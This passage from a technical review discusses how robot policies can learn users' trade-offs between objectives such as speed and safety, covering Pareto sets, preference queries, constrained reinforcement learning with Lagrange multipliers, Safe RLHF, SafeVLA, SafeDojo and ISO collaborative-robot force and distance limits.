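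- *Demonstration*: the user steers the robot once, and the program finds the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions.
- *Comparisons*: the user chooses between two runs, or between two groups of runs that the policy produced with different weights. Each choice between groups removes part of the space of weights.
- *Language*: the user describes the situation, and ChatGPT converts the description into weights.

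The team tested five scenarios, such as finding something at night without waking a child. They compared the inferred weights with weights set by experts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. In a separate evaluation, people read a scenario, watched one run made for it and one made for another scenario, and chose the run that fitted better. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

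| Information from the user | Answers | Runs watched | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | – | – | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Comparisons of single runs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Comparisons of single runs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | – |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
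| One written instruction | – | – | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Comparing groups of runs worked best. Users who watched 100 runs in groups of two gave more accurate weights than users who watched 1,000 runs in single pairs. Groups make the difference between two sets of weights easier to see because a single run may be atypical.

The similarity scores look better than they are, because equal weights, which require no information about the user, can also score well. In the examples that experts wrote for ChatGPT, the typical answer puts 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others, and equal weights have a similarity of 0.71 to that answer. If the experts' weights in the test followed the same pattern, the single demonstration did no better than equal weights, and the written instruction did worse.

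The results of the human evaluation are also modest. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues report a 17.8% advantage for groups, but this is a relative figure and amounts to about 10 percentage points. Even with the best method, people picked the run made for another scenario 35% of the time. Written instructions came second in this test despite their low similarity score, so how closely a method matches the experts' numbers may be a poor predictor of how well it pleases users.

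Changing the weights also changed how often the robot succeeded. It found the object in 68% of test episodes when exploration had the most weight, but in only 50% when safety did. A user should see this difference before choosing.

### When the rewards also have to be learned

These methods need a reward for each objective before they can infer any weights. MORAL, which Peschl and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns both the rewards and the weights. Li and Guo (2024) describe its two stages in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. MORAL first learns several rewards from demonstrations, then uses comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model to learn how to weight them.

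For the drawer task, one person might demonstrate closing the drawer quickly and another closing it gently. Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, would produce one reward from each demonstration. The program would then train a policy on a weighted sum of the two rewards, ask a person to compare pairs of runs, use the answers to update its estimate of the weights, and continue training. It adjusts a single policy as the estimate changes, so it never computes a set of policies.

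The demonstrations provide information about the objectives that overall verdicts don't. But the rewards learned from them may not separate speed from safety. The gentle demonstrator also wants the drawer shut, probably within a reasonable time, so the reward learned from that person already contains a trade-off. The weights then represent how closely to follow each demonstrator rather than how much safety to trade for speed.

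In the method of Liu and colleagues, a language model writes the rewards, and preferences determine the weights. Their paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, also proposes a way to adapt the policy when the estimated weights change:

1. Train a policy with equal weights on all the rewards.
2. Fit new weights to the preferences collected so far.
3. Move the policy towards the best behaviour for the new weights, while steering it along the Pareto front.
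4. Return to step 2 with new preferences.

Ordinary retraining in step 3 could move the policy off the front, making it temporarily worse on several objectives at once. To prevent this, *Pareto-regularised policy optimisation* combines the usual gradient, which increases the return under the new weights, with the tangent, the direction in which the front continues from the current policy. A coefficient sets how strongly the tangent influences each update.

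Liu and colleagues call the tangent a safe path that avoids losses on any objective, but it can at best avoid unnecessary losses, because on a Pareto front every gain on one objective means a loss on another. For example, moving from an even mixture of A and C to one with 60% A changes the average scores from (5.5, 5.5) to (6.4, 4.6). Following the tangent also requires a continuous path of good policies, which does not exist if A, B and C are isolated.

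In the four simulated manipulation tasks, the new method learned more steadily than the two baselines that used language models, but success rates don't measure how well the policy moved from one trade-off to another.

### The case against computing the whole set

Li and Guo argue that computing the whole Pareto set wastes effort. A user normally needs one policy, and a long list of alternatives makes the decision harder. Most training steps also go to trade-offs this user would never choose, which may leave the region they care about poorly explored. Users also cannot reliably state their weights for the objectives in advance.

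Their method therefore asks questions during training:

1. *Seed.* Train a few policies on evenly spaced weights, ignoring the user. This takes 400,000 of the 8 million simulation steps on the walking robots.
2. *Ask.* Show the user two policies and record which one they prefer. The program usually picks the pair it expects to be most informative.
3. *Learn.* Fit a Gaussian process that predicts the user's utility from a policy's scores.
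4. *Focus.* Rank the policies by predicted utility plus a bonus for uncertainty, and keep the best. Then shift a set of evenly spaced weights towards the weights of these policies. If a promising policy has a weight of 0.6 on speed, for instance, a nearby weight of 0.2 might move to 0.4.
5. *Train.* Improve the policies with the selected weights, then return to step 2. The program asks 40 questions in total.

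About 80% of the policies in each round come from the top of the ranking, and the rest explore more widely. Li and Guo added this exploration because early versions of the method got stuck on mediocre policies.

The main tests used a scripted user whose preference was always to maximise one objective. Li and Guo report how far the best policy fell short of a target of 10,000 points, and the following table converts these shortfalls into average returns. Prediction-guided MORL and separate training both try to cover the whole Pareto front.

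| Robot and preferred objective | Li and Guo | Prediction-guided MORL | Separate policies | MORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, speed | 7,638 | 6,204 | 5,281 | 4,401 |
| Hopper, jumping height | 5,413 | 3,840 | 5,097 | 239 |
| Ant, speed in one direction | 2,291 | 1,617 | 2,205 | 1,074 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | 2,459 | 2,446 | 2,458 | 2,455 |

Focusing the search helped a lot on the humanoid but hardly at all on the half-cheetah, where every method found a fast policy. Twenty questions usually worked about as well as 40, but ten were too few on some tasks. A variant that learned a weight vector instead of a utility over scores did much worse on the humanoid, with a return of 764.

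These tests are a weak check on whether the questions help. A user who cares only about speed doesn't need a Pareto method, because ordinary reinforcement learning can spend all 8 million steps on speed without asking any questions. The tests don't include that control. A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have been a better test, because the program would have had to find a point between the extremes. A user who wants B would be a harder test still. The Gaussian process could learn that B is attractive, but the standard version trains on weighted sums, so it never trains towards B.

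The version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* published at the ICML conference in 2026 includes a more convincing case. A simulated four-legged robot learned from comparisons to run like a dog, a preference that few people could express as weights in advance. Its gait was more natural and energy-efficient than those found by existing methods.

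### The case for keeping the whole set

A focused search suits one user with stable tastes. Li and Guo gave every method the same number of steps, so training a set that covers the Pareto front took no more steps than a search for one user. Ten users with different tastes would need 80 million steps of focused search, but they could share a set trained once in 8 million. On the humanoid, each user would get a weaker policy from the shared set than from a focused search.

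A user can choose from 1,000 policies without reviewing them all. If the policies lie along a front with two objectives and the user judges by a weighted sum, ten well-chosen comparisons can find the best one, because each answer halves the number of policies that remain. Mistaken answers and additional objectives increase the number of comparisons needed. The user can also answer all the questions in one sitting, whereas Li and Guo's program trains for an average of 190,000 steps between questions.

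What people want from a robot moving around them may also change with the context, as *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) points out. A weight-conditioned policy can follow such changes without retraining. Other methods also leave the choice until after training. POPL can select a policy that agrees with a few preferences from a new group, and FPL lets an operator set a target score for each axis.

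Some methods fall between estimating a whole Pareto front and searching with only one user's preferences. The method of Shao and colleagues needs only about as many initial policies as there are objectives. Most of these can be reused for every user, and each new user requires some questions and one more policy. A robot company could similarly train a coarse set of policies for everyone and refine the part that a particular customer prefers. Ip and colleagues agree with Li and Guo that estimating a whole front can take a lot of resources and ignore what the user wants, but their warning about dominated solutions applies to any search guided only by preferences.

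### What people chose for a robot arm

These arguments all depend on people being able to choose sensibly between Pareto-optimal behaviours. Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in two studies with a robot arm, reported in *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for Learning from Demonstration*. In their system, a person demonstrates a skill, an optimiser produces versions of the movement that trade off several objectives differently, and the person chooses among them.

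The first study gave 10 participants a limited choice, to check whether options from the Pareto front were worth offering and whether the optimiser used suitable objectives. The results supported both. In the second study, 20 participants used a graphical interface to explore the possible trade-offs for several tasks. The interface also learned from their choices so that it could eventually predict what a user would want for a new task.

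Preferences varied between people and between tasks, so no single trade-off suited everyone. But participants generally wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations, so copying a demonstration exactly would have been a poor guess at what they wanted. A smooth version would be a better starting point, which users could then adjust.

The studies covered only short tasks and used formulas to define the objectives. Choosing a behaviour may be harder when the system has learned the objectives from comparisons and they have no clear names. Each behaviour would also take longer to watch in longer tasks, which would favour methods that need few questions.

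## Should safety be traded against speed or imposed as a limit?

A user who chooses from a Pareto set can choose a dangerous policy. In the running example, policies A, B, C and D score (10, 1), (4, 4), (1, 10) and (3, 3) for speed and safety. A is Pareto-optimal because no other policy is as fast, and it would stay Pareto-optimal even if its safety score were −1,000. Dominance only compares policies with one another and doesn't test whether any of them is acceptable. The person who picks A may not be the one standing next to the arm. An engineer can instead set a limit on harm and look for the fastest policy within it.

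### Maximising speed within a limit

The standard formulation is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Besides the reward, the robot receives a *cost* at each step, such as 1 for every collision. The task is then to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where d is the limit. A minimum safety score works the same way. If safety must be at least 4, only B and C qualify, and B is faster, so the answer is B.

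Most algorithms turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. In the example, they maximise

speed + λ × (safety − 4).

The algorithm repeats two steps: it improves the policy for the current λ, then raises λ if safety is below 4 or lowers it if safety is above 4. For any fixed λ, the objective is a weighted sum, with weights of 1/(1 + λ) on speed and λ/(1 + λ) on safety. The engineer chooses the safety limit, and the algorithm searches for the weight that meets it.

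The method therefore has the same weakness as other weighted sums. The three Pareto-optimal policies score

A: 10 − 3λ
B: 4
C: 1 + 6λ.

A is best when λ is below 1 and C is best when it is above 1, so the algorithm never selects B. While the robot acts like A, λ rises until the algorithm switches to C. C is safer than necessary, so λ then falls until the algorithm switches back to A. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists this kind of oscillation among the method's known weaknesses. The policy the engineer gets may depend on when training stops.

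### Limits on averages and on single runs

If the robot may choose a policy at random before each run, it can follow A two-thirds of the time and C otherwise. Its average scores are then (7, 4), which meets the limit and is 3 points faster than B, but two runs in three have a safety score of 1.

A different cost avoids this. Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if its safety score is below 4 and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of runs that break the limit. If no run may break the limit, the penalty method now finds B, which beats A once λ is above 6 and always beats C. If 5% of runs may break it, the fastest option is to follow A in 5% of runs and B in the rest, for an average speed of 4.3.

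### Learning the cost from comparisons

*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a constrained method for training language models on human preferences. Raters compare chatbot answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns a cost from the harmlessness judgements. Training then maximises expected reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps expected cost below a limit.

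Comparisons alone can't support a limit, because they don't fix a zero point. Suppose a cost model gives a gentle closing of the drawer a cost of −1 and a slam a cost of 2. Adding 2 to both costs changes none of the predicted comparisons, but it moves the gentle closing above a limit of 0. Safe RLHF therefore also asks raters to label each answer safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the resulting loss for a pair of answers, which has the form

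loss = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂).

Here answer 1 is the less safe of the two, c is the predicted cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below zero.

The limit still applies to an average, so safe behaviour can offset unsafe behaviour. If a slam has a cost of 2 and a gentle closing has a cost of −1, a robot that slams the drawer every third time would meet a limit of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and develops a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*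 (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which is closer to what someone who cares about every run needs.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) presents MOPO, a method that learns neither a reward nor a cost. It maximises the probability that raters prefer the model's answers on a primary objective, while keeping the corresponding probability for each secondary objective above a minimum. For a robot arm, this could mean finding the fastest policy whose runs people judge safer than a reference policy's at least 70% of the time. Such a limit needs no zero point, but it doesn't control how dangerous the remaining runs are. Limited data can make a policy look safer than it is, so MOPO applies the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of that probability.

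If nobody knows a suitable minimum, MOPO sets it to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy that wins 70% of safety comparisons gets a minimum of 63%. If the policy falls to that level, the next minimum is about 57%. This prevents sudden losses of safety, but the minimum can keep falling over time.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO with three objectives on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. MOPO beat a leading method, Rewards-in-Context, on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.18) and humour (0.22 to 0.07), but scored slightly lower on harmlessness (0.17 to 0.20).

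### Training robots under a limit

Researchers have also used constrained training on robots with arms, but with costs that come from simulators or image models instead of human comparisons. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated mobile robot. The robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. The costs covered hazards such as repeated collisions in corners, damage to fragile items and contact with dangerous equipment.

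Compared with FLaRe, which trains only for task success, SafeVLA reduced the total number of safety violations by 84%. When the robot had to find an object and pick it up, the average fell from 43.4 violations per run to 8.1, while the success rate rose slightly, from 60.5% to 63.7%. Zhang and colleagues had set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's violations, so the limit itself required a reduction of about 80%. The result shows that the constraint works, but one-fifth of an unsafe robot's violations isn't necessarily an acceptable number.

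*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm inside a *world model*, a network that predicts video of what the robot's actions would lead to. The arm can therefore practise without real collisions. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest predicted probabilities of contact, and after each batch of runs the multiplier changes to

λ + 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2),

or to zero if the result is negative.

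In 50 trials with real Franka arms and a box in the way, SafeDojo completed the task in 76% of trials, and in 70% it did so without touching the box. The corresponding figures for SafeVLA were 40% and 36%. WoVR, which was trained only for task success, completed 66% of trials, but only 22% without contact. SafeDojo's lead over WoVR is therefore 10 percentage points if all completed trials count, and 48 if only those without contact do.

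The limit seems to have contributed less than the formula suggests. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so λ changes slowly and its starting value matters. On one simulated task, starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 led to safe success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%, so the team still had to choose a good starting weight by hand. The selected policy's predicted cost was 0.10, well below the limit of 0.2.

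### Putting safety first

A *lexicographic* rule ranks the objectives by importance, here with safety first, and compares two policies on speed only if they tie on safety. In the running example, this rule selects C. On a real arm, exact ties are rare, so speed would rarely affect the choice. A more useful version treats all safety scores at or above a threshold as equal. With a threshold of 4, B and C tie on safety, so the rule selects B, which is faster.

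Tayal and Nambi apply a similar priority in each situation that the robot meets. Their method trains a second network, a *safety critic*, to estimate the worst moment that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on:

V(s) = max over policies of [min over future steps t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)],

where ℓ is a safety margin that becomes negative when the robot violates a limit. Because the formula takes a minimum instead of a sum, many safe moments can't offset a dangerous one. When the critic rates the robot's action as safe, the policy learns only from the task reward. Otherwise it learns only to become safer.

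In a simulated task where a Franka arm had to reach a target without touching an obstacle, this method succeeded in 45% of episodes, compared with 34% for SafeVLA and 10% without any safety mechanism. The average costs were 3.5, 13.4 and 45.0, respectively. On a simulated wheeled robot, using the same critic as a penalty with an adjustable weight lowered success from 54% to 33%, which suggests the strict priority helped. But the critic is only an estimate, and the arm still failed in more than half of its episodes.

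A *run-time filter* imposes a limit after training, by correcting unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. AEGIS, from *VLSA* (2025), does this with a geometric model of the obstacles. *SafeDojo* reports the following averages over 16 simulated arm tasks:

| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
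| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |

The filter prevented the most collisions, but it also stopped the robot from finishing many tasks. Even with the filter, the arm hit something in nearly one run in five. A hard limit in the software relies on the robot's estimate of where things are, so it can fail when that estimate is wrong.

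### What the standards require

Factories already treat safety as a limit. The current edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative robots (ISO, 2025). Two of its methods let a robot move under its own control near people. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot far enough away to stop before a person reaches it. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but restricts how hard it can be.

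The required distance depends on speed, so a slower arm can work closer to people. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm about 0.25 metres, so they must start at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor errors.

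Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow accidental contact to go beyond the onset of pain. The standard lists separate limits for 29 places on the body, most of them preliminary. To obtain better figures, they gradually increased the load on 112 volunteers until it became slightly painful. Men and women had different thresholds in some places, so a limit also depends on which group it should protect and what share of that group. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, so permitted contact may still hurt.

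ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. A policy that is acceptable with a soft gripper may be unacceptable with a knife. A good safety score in training therefore can't replace measurements on the finished installation. The standard covers only workplaces that restrict public access, so it doesn't define what is acceptable in a home.

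### Do low speed and low effort measure safety?

Several methods in earlier sections use low joint velocity, small movements or low effort to represent safety or gentleness. Robot safety guidance has long included speed limits. OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety regulator, reports that the American standard of the time recommended a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second while a person was programming a robot.

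Speed is only part of what makes an impact harmful. Behrens and colleagues use a simplified model in which

peak force ≈ speed × √(mass × stiffness),

where the mass is the moving mass that the person feels and the stiffness is that of the body part. Halving the speed halves the force. But at the same speed, the heavier of the two pendulums in their experiments, at 16.5 kilograms, would hit 59% harder than the lighter one, at 6.5 kilograms. Shape matters too, because a small, hard edge concentrates the force.

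Joint velocity is a poorer measure of danger than speed at the point of contact. If the shoulder joint turns at 1 radian per second, the gripper moves at 0.8 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres from the joint, but at only 0.3 metres per second when it is 0.3 metres away. Neither measure is enough by itself, because a slow arm can injure someone by pressing their hand against a table, and a fast arm is harmless if nobody is within reach.

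Low effort is no better a measure in Meta-World, because the penalty depends on the size of the commanded movement, not on how hard the gripper presses. Counting collisions is closer to measuring harm, but *SafeDojo* acknowledges that its yes-or-no labels leave out contact force and near misses. SafeVLA adds 1 to the safety cost for each step in which the robot collides in a corner and 1 in total for knocking a knife off a table, so a single step of collision counts as much as a falling knife.

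A better cost function would compare the measured force and pressure with the limit for the body part at risk, and include the distance to the nearest person. It would need sensors as well as human comparisons.

### Choosing the threshold

Engineers often have to choose a safety limit before they know how much speed they will lose by imposing it. A Pareto set lets them see the trade-off before they choose. In the running example, moving from A to B gains 3 points of safety and loses 6 points of speed, while moving from B to C gains 6 points of safety and loses only 3 points of speed. An engineer who had planned to require a safety score of 4 might then decide to require 10. The set also shows that a limit of 11 is impossible to meet, whereas the Lagrangian method would keep raising λ without ever meeting it.

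The two approaches work well together. An engineer can compute the Pareto set, choose a limit, remove the policies that break it and let users choose among the rest. The check should cover each policy's worst runs as well as its average, and a run-time limit is still needed for situations the tests missed. The search also has to find policies near the limit. If it misses B, as weighted sums do, removing A leaves the user with a speed of 1 instead of 4.
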